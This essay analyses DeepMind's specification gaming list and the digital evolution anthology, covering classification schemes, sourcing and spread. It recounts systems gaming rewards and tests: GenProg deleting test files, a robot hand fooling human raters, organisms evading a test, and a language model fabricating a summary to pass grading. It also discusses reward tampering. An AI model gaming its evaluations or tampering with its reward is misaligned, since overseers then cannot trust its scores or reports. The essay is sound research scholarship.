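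Even the same people can classify similar behaviour differently. Cully and colleagues searched for the fastest gait a six-legged robot could manage for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues treat this as a legitimate solution. The sequel, by Dharna and colleagues, describes a simulated humanoid that Batra and colleagues trained to find varied ways of moving. They removed the usual rule that ends a run when the robot falls, and it dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips. Dharna and colleagues call this an "exploit", compare it with the elbow-walker and file it under reward hacking.

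If anything, the humanoid seems to be the weaker case of gaming, because Batra and colleagues removed the rule to see what would happen.

### Whose intention counts?

The definition refers to the designer's intent, but several people may have helped create the task. In one row of the master list, an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge makes a key reappear by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the original console. The row includes a note that this may be an intentional feature of the game, with a link to a discussion. No other row in the copy includes a note of doubt about whether its example belongs on the list.

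If the game's makers intended the key to return, the agent did not exploit a bug. It could still have been gaming the task, because the people who trained it may have wanted something else. This happened in the boat race, where the game counted points as its makers intended. The row doesn't show what the agent gained from the key, so a reader can't tell from the list whether it was gaming the task.

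Doug Lenat's program Eurisko raises the same problem. It won a fleet-building competition two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for example by entering a very large number of stationary, defenceless ships. Lenat presumably wanted to win, so the program went against the organisers' intentions but not his. Another row describes a tactic that a human player might be proud of. A simulated footballer has to score against a goalkeeper, and it kicks the ball out of play, which forces the goalkeeper to leave the goal to throw it back in.

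Three rows come from simulations in which nobody had set the evolving creatures a goal. Charles Ofria, for instance, was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and did not want them to get faster at copying themselves. He tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test's inputs never changed, so the organisms evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves until the test was over. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms began sometimes skipping the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

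Ofria's organisms had to get past a filter but had no objective to satisfy. They clearly resemble the other cases, and both the master list and the anthology include them. But neither the list's definition nor the anthology's heading, misspecified fitness functions, quite fits them.

### The skin-lesion entry

At least two entries are no longer on the list. In November 2018, Jason Kottke quoted several entries in a blog post, *How AI Agents Cheat*, including one about the skin cancer classifier that associated rulers with malignancy. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* described the same entry that month.

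An undated post by Healthcare Economist quotes it too, along with a similar entry about chest x-rays. A model meant to detect pneumonia instead identified which machine had taken the picture, because some machines and hospitals were used for sicker patients. The post also quotes the football entry, which cites a 2019 paper, so both medical entries were probably still on the list in 2019 or later.

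Neither is among the 62 rows of the 2024 copy. The copy gives no reason for their removal, and Krakovna's retrospective doesn't mention any removals.

One plausible reason is that the fault lay in the data rather than the objective, an objection one of Armstrong's readers had made to the mascara example. But the copy still includes the networks that exploited the alternating order of edible and poisonous mushrooms, a fault in how the experimenters presented their data. It also includes an image classifier that inferred labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive.

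One could defend the difference on the grounds that the alternating order and the file locations were accidents of the experiment, while the ruler and the x-ray machine carried real information about the patients. If Krakovna applied such a rule, she did not write it in the sheet.

### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Krakovna used the list in her own research to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In her retrospective, she wrote that reward gaming happens when people design the reward function incorrectly, while reward tampering happens when they implement it incorrectly or when it is embedded in the environment, where the agent can affect it. Her example of reward gaming was the boat race, and her example of reward tampering was an exploit in the Atari game Q\*bert.

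A team at the University of Freiburg had trained an agent on the game with a simple evolutionary algorithm, and the agent found two exploits. In the one Krakovna discussed, the agent completes the first level in a particular sequence, and the game fails to advance to the next. The platforms start to blink, and the agent collects points until the episode ends. According to Lehman and colleagues, the best score reported for the game had been around 24,000, and this exploit raised it to nearly a million. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Nobody designed the game to award points this way, so the fault is in the implementation.

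In the other exploit, the agent lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, scores points for the kill and repeats this indefinitely. The two collections give different reasons why this works. According to the anthology, a bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life, which would make the exploit reward tampering, like the blinking platforms. According to the master list, the kill earns enough points for an extra life. In that case the game is following its own rules and the agent has found a loop that keeps earning points, which is reward gaming, like the boat race. Classifying the exploit therefore requires knowing how the game's code handles the jump, and the row doesn't include that detail.

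Krakovna also noticed that her category combined two rather different behaviors, exploiting implementation bugs and gaining control of the channel that delivers an agent's reward. There were plenty of examples of the first, but she knew of no real example of the second. She thought this was probably because agents at the time had too few actions available.

Later researchers kept the distinction but changed how the terms relate. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) makes reward hacking the general term and lists specification gaming and reward tampering as two of its six kinds. Each kind comes with warning signs for detecting problems during training. Specification gaming should show up as a high score with poor performance on the true objective. The signs of tampering include sudden spikes in reward and impossible scores. The blinking platforms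 would count as tampering by those signs, which is also how Krakovna classified them.

### Where a specification goes wrong

In their 2020 article for DeepMind, Krakovna and colleagues sorted examples by what had gone wrong in the specification. One source of trouble is reward shaping, the partial credit that designers add to help an agent learn. It can change which behaviour earns the most reward unless it is "potential-based". In that form of shaping, the designer gives every situation *s* a value Φ(*s*), and the bonus for moving from *s* to a new situation *s′* is

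γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is a number, usually just below 1, by which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the bonuses round any closed loop add up to zero, because the agent pays back on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. The designers of the bicycle agent broke this rule by not charging it for riding away from its goal, so each circle made a profit.

A designer can also describe the final outcome incompletely. For the robot arm that tipped its Lego brick over, Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Conditions like these are easy to forget because a person stacking bricks would never think of violating them.

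Designers can train a reward model on people's judgements instead of writing the reward by hand. This helps when an outcome is easier to recognise than to describe, but the judgements can be wrong. In one experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged how well it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the single camera angle, and the experimenters fixed it by adding visual depth cues. The reward model can also generalise badly. The master list has rows on three Atari games in which the learned model rewarded actions that only seemed to lead to success, such as shots that barely missed a spider.

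Simulator bugs are another source of specification gaming. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption that the agent can exploit, which can also happen in the real world, where there are no simulator bugs. In their hypothetical example, the designers of a system for managing road traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

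The last source is the assumption that an agent can't affect its own specification. In the real world, a reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are in people's heads, and an agent might change either. The traffic system could nudge drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach instead of giving them useful directions. A very advanced system might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward. The 2020 article calls this reward tampering, a narrower use of the term than Krakovna's a few months earlier. Under the narrower meaning, the blinking platforms in Q\*bert would belong with the simulator bugs.

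In their article, Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego brick at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was a play by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and was pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. The researchers say the two differ in whether the specification was right, and that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Thompson's circuit is somewhere in the middle of the spectrum, which would explain why two careful collections disagree about it.

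### Sorting by the repair

Dharna and colleagues, who use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably, offer a more practical division. They separate flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints because the two need different repairs. Designers have to revise a flawed reward, but they can repair an underconstrained environment by fixing bugs or enforcing rules they had left unstated.

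Researchers saw both kinds in StarCraft II. They rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which could regenerate their shields. Instead of finishing off the enemy, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers fixed this flaw in the reward, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek game was harder to classify. In an early version, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalised agents that left it, which changed both the environment and the reward. Dharna and colleagues list the example under environmental weaknesses but say it could easily have gone under flawed rewards. They call the boundary between the categories "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints define a task together.

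### A separate list for goal misgeneralisation

Shah, Varma and colleagues note in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the specification is correct. Such cases can't meet the master list's definition because the system is not exploiting the objective, so Shah, Krakovna and colleagues announced a separate spreadsheet for them in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022).

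Their main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert in the same environment always took the correct route, and the agent learned that following the expert brought high reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert too, although it could observe that its reward was now negative.

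The split is not entirely clear-cut. In the 2020 article, the choice of training environment was part of the specification, and one could argue that an environment with a perfectly reliable guide was a bad choice. The agent that followed the guide would then belong on the original list.

A more useful test is whether the system scores well while it misbehaves. The boat in the lagoon was earning more than it could by racing, whereas the agent that followed the anti-expert was losing reward. By this test the mushroom networks were gaming, because they scored very well without learning anything about mushrooms. The skin-lesion classifier is closer to goal misgeneralisation, since relying on rulers would lower its score on photographs where rulers were unrelated to the diagnosis. That would be another reason to remove it from the master list, though there is no sign that it moved to the new one.

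### What the spreadsheet leaves to the reader

None of these divisions appears in the 2024 copy of the master list, which has no category column. The rows are in roughly alphabetical order, so those with similar titles sit together, including seven that begin with "Evolved creatures" and four that begin with "Reward modeling". The two Q\*bert rows are also next to each other, but a reader can't tell from the list that Krakovna considered one of them reward tampering.

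Anyone who wants a particular kind of case has to read all 62 descriptions and often some of the papers. Searching for "bug" brings up 11 rows. Two match only because they describe a "debugging algorithm", and another is the Montezuma's Revenge entry, which may not involve a bug, according to its note. The search misses an aircraft-landing program that exploited overflow errors and the hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes. It also misses some video game robots that learned to wiggle up walls, because their row doesn't mention the little-known game engine bug that Lehman and colleagues identify as the cause.

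This makes it hard to use the list for counting. Someone who wanted to know what share of the cases came from faulty rewards and what share from faulty simulators would have to classify every row first, and two people doing this could easily get different totals. The blinking platforms in Q\*bert show how much depends on the scheme:

| Scheme | Where the blinking platforms go |
|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Unintended debugging |
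| Krakovna's retrospective, around the end of 2019 | Reward tampering |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Simulator bugs |
| Dharna and colleagues, 2026 | Environmental weaknesses |

The authors chose the entries for 2018 and 2019 themselves, and those for 2020 and 2026 follow from the definitions. A single category column would have tied Krakovna to one of these schemes, and she had changed how she used "reward tampering" within months. A column for the immediate cause, such as a bug, a badly chosen score or a mistaken human judge, would have avoided most of that difficulty and left users with much less to read.

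## How were the examples checked?

Lehman and colleagues got the anthology's stories from scientists who had worked on the experiments, and vouched for the result. Krakovna linked each entry in the master list to its original source and left readers to check it.

### What "fact-checked" covers

In the abstract, Lehman and colleagues call their anthology a "written, fact-checked collection" of first-hand accounts. Later in the paper, they say they wanted to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists".

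"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" describes in some detail how its anecdotes were collected. The organisers sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for the paper. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author, an arrangement copied from an earlier paper that Tim Taylor had organised.

The people who compiled the examples don't describe how they validated them. They may have asked for code, logs or videos, or rejected stories that didn't hold up, but they don't mention doing so.

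Co-authorship provided some checking, because researchers had to put their names to their stories in front of their colleagues, and people who had worked on the same experiment could correct each other. But co-authorship was also the reward for a good story, and the organisers were choosing what they called a "greatest hits" collection, so contributors had some reason to make their stories as appealing as possible. The journal *Artificial Life* published the anthology in 2020, so referees probably read it too. A referee could notice that a story made no sense, but couldn't easily find out what had happened in a laboratory twenty years earlier.

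Some of the accounts are also second-hand. Adrian Thompson, who evolved the circuit with the disconnected logic gate, is not an author of the anthology. Lehman and colleagues cite his published paper and tell his story for comparison with someone else's.

### What a memory can prove

The evidence varies a good deal from story to story. One anecdote in the anthology combines three cases in which evolution found designs that scored well but no expert would accept. Earlier papers describe two of them. Christian Gagné and colleagues published work in 2008 on evolving optical systems, one of which had a lens more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They reported in 1999 that the evolved layouts could not be accepted "by anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

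The third case has no earlier paper. William Punch was working with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched their energy model, the algorithm broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues include an exchange in quotation marks, in which the physicists ask why the algorithm violated the laws of physics and Punch's team asks why the model failed to catch the problem.

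Punch is a good witness to the main event, because he worked on the search and the result was simple and strange enough to remember. He is less reliable on what people said and why the physicists left. The physicists are unnamed, so readers have only his account. He is also unlikely to remember figures that nobody wrote down at the time, such as how many runs ended this way.

A story about tic-tac-toe has the same gap. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play a version of the game that requires five in a row on an infinitely large board. One evolved player made moves extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The anthology reports that this won "a lot" of matches but gives no count, and the account appeared 21 years after the class.

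Sims's falling creatures are much better documented. Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes Sims's 1994 paper, which warns that creatures can reach high speeds "by simply falling over" and that it can be necessary to prevent this. A video also survives, and Sims took part in the anthology, so there is little doubt that the example is real.

Lehman and colleagues rightly argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise, which was the condition for getting into the anthology. But experimenters can be wrong about why something surprising happened, and some contributors ran further tests to find out. When Babak Hodjat's system for evolving sets of rules produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work, the experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring and tested a solution on every possible case. It passed them all. They then examined the code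 and found that the solution relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules.

### What the links lead to

Sorted by kind of original source, mainly according to where the link leads, the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of the master list, come out as follows:

| Kind of source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Journal, conference or workshop paper | 18 |
| Preprint | 18 |
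| Blog of a company or university laboratory | 7 |
| Personal blog or project page | 5 |
| Video | 3 |
| Press or magazine article | 3 |
| Talk | 3 |
| Informal paper on its author's web page | 2 |
| Forum comment or GitHub issue | 2 |
| Tweet | 1 |

More than half of the entries therefore rest on a formal paper or a preprint. The table probably understates how many went through peer review, because some preprints may have appeared in journals later. It counts the anthology, which is the original source for two entries, as a preprint. Two other entries name a research paper but link to a company's blog post about it, and the table counts them as blogs.

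A list can cite a peer-reviewed paper for a story that the referees never reviewed. The master list cites a 2001 paper in *Nature* for Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves during a test. Lehman and colleagues cite the same paper, but only for the research Ofria was doing when the problem came up. Such episodes seldom got into papers, so this one may not be in the *Nature* paper.

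Conversely, an informal source can be fairly easy to check. The entry about a robot arm that moved a block to its target by moving the table cites an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. The issue is about a simulated task that OpenAI had released publicly, so other people could train an arm on it and see what happened. Nobody can rerun Punch's example of the carbon atoms unless the physicists' energy model still exists somewhere.

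Videos are good evidence of what a system did but weaker evidence of why. Jesús Higueras scored simulated creatures by their average height, hoping they would stick to the ceiling, but one of them shot out of bounds instead. His video is both the original and the credited source for the entry. Viewers can see the creature leave, but they have to take his word for the scoring rule and the physics bug he blames.

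### GenProg's two entries

GenProg repairs faulty programs with an evolutionary algorithm that scores each program by the number of tests it passes. The master list cites a 2013 keynote by Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, for two entries, one about a sorting program and one about deleted files.

Weimer's *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) gave each case a single slide. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether "the output of sort is in sorted order". GenProg's repair was to "always output the empty set", which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Weimer added that more tests produce a better repair.

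The master list repeats both quoted phrases exactly but leaves out the laboratory and the remark about more tests. The phrases are Weimer's own shorthand for an audience, but the list labels them "Evaluation metric" and "Solution", which could suggest that they come from the test code. The anthology adds that the original program had failed only sometimes, so GenProg had replaced a partly working program with one that never returned any numbers.

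Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and Eric Schulte, who all worked on GenProg, helped write the anthology, but no author lists an affiliation with Lincoln Laboratory. So even this account comes from the people who built the tool rather than from those who ran the test.

The master list's summary of the other case leaves out a more important detail. The tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. According to the master list, GenProg "learns to delete the target output files" and make the program output nothing. Weimer's slide is much the same. According to the anthology's fuller version, many programs suddenly got perfect scores after several generations, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and with the files missing, the tests gave every other program in the population full marks too.

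On this account, a single program had broken the test for all the others, and most of the programs with perfect scores had not deleted anything. The word "learns" in the master list suggests that the population gradually picked up a trick, so the entry would mislead readers about how evolutionary algorithms find loopholes.

The dates differ as well. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer for the case of the deleted files. That paper is about repairing assembly code, which Weimer's slide also mentions, so the case is probably at least three years older than the master list implies.

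Weimer's published keynote in the conference proceedings contains neither story. It is three pages long, including the references, and in it he promises only a frank discussion of mistakes, "time permitting". Lehman and colleagues still cite it for the sorting program, so a reader who checked the citation might reasonably suspect that the story was a legend. The slides show that Weimer was telling the story five years before the anthology appeared, which makes it less likely that he improved it for the anthology. They don't confirm it independently, because he contributed to the anthology as well.

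The slides also contain cases that neither list includes. GenProg had to fix a web server with a security hole in the function that receives data from users. It passed the only five tests by removing the function. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. GenProg also created programs that emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose servers the developers were using, warned them that they looked like spammers.

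### A comment and a tweet

The entry on the image classifier is supported by much less evidence. An evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a program that classified images, but the program reportedly used a "timing attack" to infer the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. A timing attack extracts hidden information from how long an operation takes. This could work if the images in each category were stored together and some parts of the drive took longer to read. The program would also have needed a way to measure time, and the summary includes no explanation of how it got one.

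The source is a 2013 comment by someone named Ierymenko on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Ierymenko posted it under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees, presumably to compare the program with people who game a ranking. Krakovna credits the example to Branwen, and her summary is almost word for word the line on Branwen's page, with the commenter's name and the article's title added. Neither version names a paper, a set of images or a date for the experiment.

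This is one person's word, offered in passing during a conversation about something else. It is still easier to check than the tank story and the three stories that Irpan heard, because readers know who made the comment, can read it, and could ask Ierymenko for more details.

Krakovna took several other summaries from Branwen with few changes, including those about the soccer robot and the bicycle. The master list therefore matches Branwen's account rather than Armstrong's on the disputed point of where the bicycle circled, and it repeats the error if Branwen was wrong.

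The entry on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, is different because it directly quotes its source, a tweet by Custard Smingleigh (almost certainly a pseudonym). The entry adds nothing to the tweet. It doesn't link to a video or code, and readers can't tell how long the training took or how the robot's speed was measured. Krakovna credits the example to a Tumblr blog, so it had circulated as an entertaining story before it reached her.

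The reasoning in the tweet is sound. If a reward counts speed in either direction and the only penalty comes from sensors on the front, driving backwards earns the reward and avoids the penalty. Anyone who owns the same robot can check where its bumper is. But a person could have worked this out without training anything, and the story would make a good joke. It illustrates a badly chosen reward whether or not it happened, which is what people said in defence of the tank story. It is weak evidence that such things happen, and the other 61 entries would be barely affected if it turned out to be invented.

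### Summaries that supply a motive

At least six entries in the 2024 copy describe a program as if it acted on purpose. An agent playing Road Runner "kills itself" at the end of level 1 "to avoid losing in level 2". Another program "deliberately dies" in Bubble Bobble because it will reappear in a more useful place. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera "pretends to grasp an object", and the summary adds that this was "to trick the human evaluator".

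Training made the robot hand more likely to repeat movements that people rated highly. This would produce the same behaviour in a system with no representation of an evaluator, so the evidence doesn't show that the hand was trying to deceive anyone. A more careful summary would be that the hand moved between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it.

Similarly, the entry on Ofria's organisms describes them as evolving to "play dead" so that they would not be eliminated. Selection alone explains this result, without any intent on the organisms' part, because the test deleted the ones that copied themselves faster.

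Researchers were already describing algorithms as if they had intentions before Krakovna and her contributors did. Lehman and colleagues refer to evolution's "creative mischief", and Weimer compared automated program repair to a whiny child who was told to get into the bath but wasn't told to wash. Most researchers would read such phrases as shorthand for "this scored well". The phrases are more of a problem in a list also used to explain AI risk to outsiders, who may be trying to find out whether a system intends to deceive anyone.

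The Elite Dangerous entry contains a mistake and its correction in the same cell. The summary opens with the claim that the game's AI "started crafting overly powerful weapons", followed by a quoted explanation that a networking issue had apparently allowed the weapons' properties to merge.

### Broken links and silent corrections

Readers can check the examples against their sources only while the links work. If a journal article's address changes, a reader can search for the title, but a deleted tweet or forum comment is much harder to replace, and the master list has no column for archived copies. The Roomba entry quotes the text of its tweet, so losing the tweet would matter fairly little. If the source for the timing attack entry disappeared, readers would have only a paraphrase and no way to check it against the original. Links to pictures and videos could also break. The file for the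 Montezuma's Revenge key is on somebody's Dropbox account, and several videos in the anthology have shortened goo.gl addresses, which work only as long as Google redirects them.

The master list also has no record of changes. Readers can submit new examples through a form, but there is no separate way to report a mistake and no column for when someone last checked an entry. Small errors in the 2024 copy suggest that nobody was checking it systematically. For instance, the two entries on Eurisko cite the same magazine article, but one credits it to Johnson (1984) and the other to Lenat (1983).

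Removals were just as hard to interpret. When an entry disappeared without explanation, as the skin cancer and chest x-ray classifiers did, readers couldn't tell whether Krakovna had found a factual error, decided that the case didn't fit the definition, or deleted the row by accident.

Lehman and colleagues first released the anthology in 2018, but it cites work from 2019, so they must have revised it at least once. They did not mark the changes, but readers can compare the earlier versions kept on preprint servers. Visitors to a public spreadsheet normally see only its current version. The skin cancer and x-ray entries are still known because bloggers quoted them while they were on the list.

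## How did the lists become standard material?

The anthology went online on 9 March 2018 and reached readers outside its field within about two weeks. On 24 March Slashdot (2018), a news and discussion site for programmers, quoted a *Popular Science* article about it, and readers replied with stories. In one, a programmer penalised a bot for the time it spent away from the centre of a maze. The bot couldn't find a way through, so it jumped off the edge of the simulated area, which ended the run and limited the penalty. The story closely resembles one Irpan had heard from a coworker, and neither came with a source.

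Adrian Colyer summarised the anthology by Lehman and colleagues on his computer science blog on 30 March. He told readers that its anecdotes could make them "the life and soul of the party" and retold 11. Seven were about faulty fitness functions and simulator bugs. The other four were successes or parallels with biology, such as robots that evolved to signal food when next to poison. Colyer connected the paper to AI safety and added that people who design token schemes might face the same problem with incentives.

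Janelle Shane's post *When algorithms surprise us*, published on AI Weirdness on 13 April 2018, also retold 11 examples, but all of hers were loopholes. She warned that programmers have to be very careful about which problem they set, because machine learning will probably find any easier route. She reassured readers that killing all humans is really hard, so an algorithm would bake a cake instead if that also solved the problem.

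Shane's versions are livelier than the originals and slightly less accurate. According to the anthology, the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents won "a lot" of matches, but in Shane's post it suddenly began winning all its games. She also wrote that an algorithm found where the correct answers were stored and deleted them. Her post reached the discussion site MetaFilter four days later, under a title taken from her text, *(they first learned to manipulate time to make this possible)* (2018). A reader there asked how the algorithm was able to delete the answers, and suspected bad programming. According to the anthology's fuller account, the answer files were stored where the evolved programs could reach them, which partly answers the question.

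On 20 April, Improbable Research, the organisation behind the Ig Nobel Prizes, published *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers*, which quoted one story from the anthology, about the video game robots that wiggled up walls. In June, Lehman, Misevic and Clune discussed their paper on the podcast Software Engineering Daily, in the episode *Digital Evolution with Joel Lehman, Dusan Misevic, and Jeff Clune* (2018).

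### The spreadsheet in the press

Tom Simonite wrote about the master list for *Wired* that August. His story, which The Lowdown Blog (2018) reposted, described Krakovna as the keeper of "a crowdsourced list of AI bugs" with more than three dozen incidents. She told him that researchers didn't want to wait until such behaviour appeared in the real world.

PeerJ's *Algorithms Acting Out* copied a sidebar that gave five examples in a line or two each, including Thompson's circuit and the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. According to the sidebar, algorithms had also exploited flaws in the rules of Elite Dangerous to invent powerful weapons. The sidebar omitted the networking problem that was probably to blame.

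One reader of Boing Boing's *There's something eerie about bots that teach themselves to cheat* (2018), which appeared the same month, wanted links to the studies. Another regretted that the media had credited DeepMind's list rather than the anthology. The spreadsheet has columns for links and credits, but writers who copied only the descriptions left these out.

The list drew more attention in November. Big Think reported that it was "making its way around Twitter's scientific community" and called it a delight. Hackaday described it as a "master list of scholarly references", though it also cites forum comments and videos. Users of a programmers' forum swapped favourite examples in a thread called *A.I. gone wrong*. The games site Kotaku mentioned Krakovna's work in an article about an AI that found accidental shortcuts in Sonic the Hedgehog.

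Writers drew opposite lessons from the same examples. Jason Kottke's *How AI Agents Cheat* moved from creatures that ate their children directly to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. Irpan had collected real examples partly because he was sick of that story. Mind Matters' *AI, it turns out, can solve any problem* (2018) used the list to mock AI, which could solve anything "as long as we are not too persnickety about what we consider a solution". Both readings have some basis, because the systems were good at finding high scores and nothing in their training specified what the designer had meant.

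The comments on Boing Boing's *A catalog of ingenious cheats developed by machine-learning systems*, from 12 November, show how quickly a copied list can diverge from its original. One reader pointed out that the version under discussion had been edited and was missing a few rows, and linked to the full one. People evidently still told stories without sources, even though the list included them. Another reader passed on a story from a Dutch roboticist, whose team had tried to teach soccer robots to avoid collisions. One robot avoided them by leaving the field.

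### Two books in 2019

Shane published a popular book on AI, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, in 2019. She told the magazine Penumbric that she became interested in the subject through a 2002 lecture at Michigan State University, where Eric Goodman described algorithms that solved problems in strange and unexpected ways. Lehman and colleagues complained that spoken stories reached few people, but Shane, who heard them at the lecture, went on to write for a very large audience.

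*The Weird World of AI*, an extract from Shane's book, lists five principles. Two summarise specification gaming quite well: an AI will do exactly what it is told, or at least try to, and it will take the path of least resistance. The others say that AI has roughly the brainpower of a worm, doesn't understand the problem it is meant to solve, and is dangerous because it isn't smart enough. Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil* introduced Shane as a scientist who, in her spare time, lets AI be weird.

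Shane agrees with Krakovna's team at DeepMind that the instructions are at fault. But the team expects stronger algorithms to find more intricate loopholes, whereas a reader of Shane's book could reasonably conclude that the problem will shrink as AI gets smarter.

The other book was *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the journalist Tom Chivers's book about people who worry about AI risk. In August 2019 Jamie Bartlett recommended the anthology on Twitter after finding it through an *Atlantic* article. In his tweet, which New Savanna reproduced in *Machine creativity Zuckerberg style* (2019), he singled out the tic-tac-toe story and mentioned that Chivers had told it too.

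### On the reading list

In April 2020, Google DeepMind (2020) published the article by Krakovna and her colleagues, which was better suited to teaching than a spreadsheet. It defines the problem and explains its causes with a handful of cases, so students have an argument to follow. In the copy Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, Krakovna's original blog post opens with a note that refers readers to the article and a recorded talk for "a more detailed introduction".

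AI safety courses tend to use the article to lead into methods that learn from human judgement. BlueDot, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, puts it first in *Unit 2* of a 2023 course, followed by two readings about training systems on human preferences. A student fellowship on AI alignment at MIT also puts the article first in its *Week 2*. Fellows then read about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a language model's answers become its reward, and about models that learned to mislead people through this training.

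This order makes sense because the examples show that a hand-written reward can go wrong, and the obvious response is to let people judge the behaviour instead. The article already includes a case where that failed, the robot hand that hovered between the camera and the ball. Students who remember it are less likely to assume that human feedback solves the problem.

In *CAIAC Papers Week 1* (2025), notes from a similar fellowship at Columbia University, a student wrote that agents often exploit reward specifications instead of performing the task. The student took the examples to show "the brittleness of formal reward functions" and how hard it is to anticipate everything. That is a fair summary of the first half of the article, though its later sections on human judgement and reward tampering go further.

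The talk that Krakovna recommends is part of *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, which Google DeepMind released in early 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. The course takes 75 minutes, including a three-minute quiz and a ten-minute talk called "Where can misaligned goals come from?", which covers specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation.

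The quiz is in Shah and Krakovna, in *AGI safety course workbook*. Students classify four failures by asking whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system is acting competently towards some goal:

| | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation | Capability misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect training data | Yes | No | No |
| Acting competently towards a goal | Yes | Yes | No |

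Two of the four failures, the Q\*bert agent that lures an enemy off the platforms and the flipped Lego brick, come from the master list. The other two involve language models, one that gives detailed instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house and one that can't repeat an odd string of text. Students may also answer "It depends". Here the old examples are used to practise telling failures apart, and they don't need to be surprising.

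The quiz wrongly cites an "OpenAI gym bug report (2018)" for the Lego case, which comes from a 2017 research paper. The master list cites a bug report for another case, an OpenAI task in which a different robot arm moved a table instead of a block, so somebody probably mixed up the two cases.

University courses outside AI safety have used the list to teach a more practical lesson. Hasegawa-Johnson's slides *Reward Hacking*, for a spring 2026 course on artificial intelligence at the University of Illinois, link to the spreadsheet as "an entertaining list" and then work through two examples. One is the Lego brick. The other, credited to a 2019 paper, is a pinball player that gets the ball to a scoring switch and keeps nudging the table so the ball rolls back and forth over the switch forever.

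Hasegawa-Johnson then covers reasoning models that cheated at chess, and Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The slides end with advice on choosing a metric. It should be a direct cause of the goal, and the designer should watch the goal itself as closely as possible and regularly check whether the stated goal still describes what people want. Someone teaching alignment would probably object that this works only while somebody can observe the goal, but the advice is more useful than that objection to an engineer building an ordinary system.

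Material for other audiences uses the same cases. The boat race is the first example in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In December 2023 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released *Specification gaming: how AI can turn your wishes against you*, a video that explains the Lego brick and the hovering hand. The first half of its title comes from the article by Krakovna and colleagues.

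### What researchers borrow

Researchers often cite the article for its definition without repeating its stories. Shah and colleagues open their paper on goal misgeneralisation with specification gaming because they need a familiar problem to contrast with their own subject.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026) cites the article for the term in its opening sentence. It then turns the definition into a test. An action counts as gaming if a model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function.

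Both changes make the definition easier to apply to language models. The people who use a language model are rarely the people who trained it, so the test covers the intentions of both. An "evaluation function" is easier to identify than a "literal objective", because the experimenters can write one and show it to the model. In one of their tasks, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The grading code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. A model that invents a summary without mentioning the empty file has gamed the task.

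This version omits Krakovna's condition that the behaviour must be "clearly a hack". That makes sense for an experiment, since a fixed rule lets researchers count cases without arguing about each one. But some of the counted behaviour, such as the invented summary, is duller than anything on the master list.

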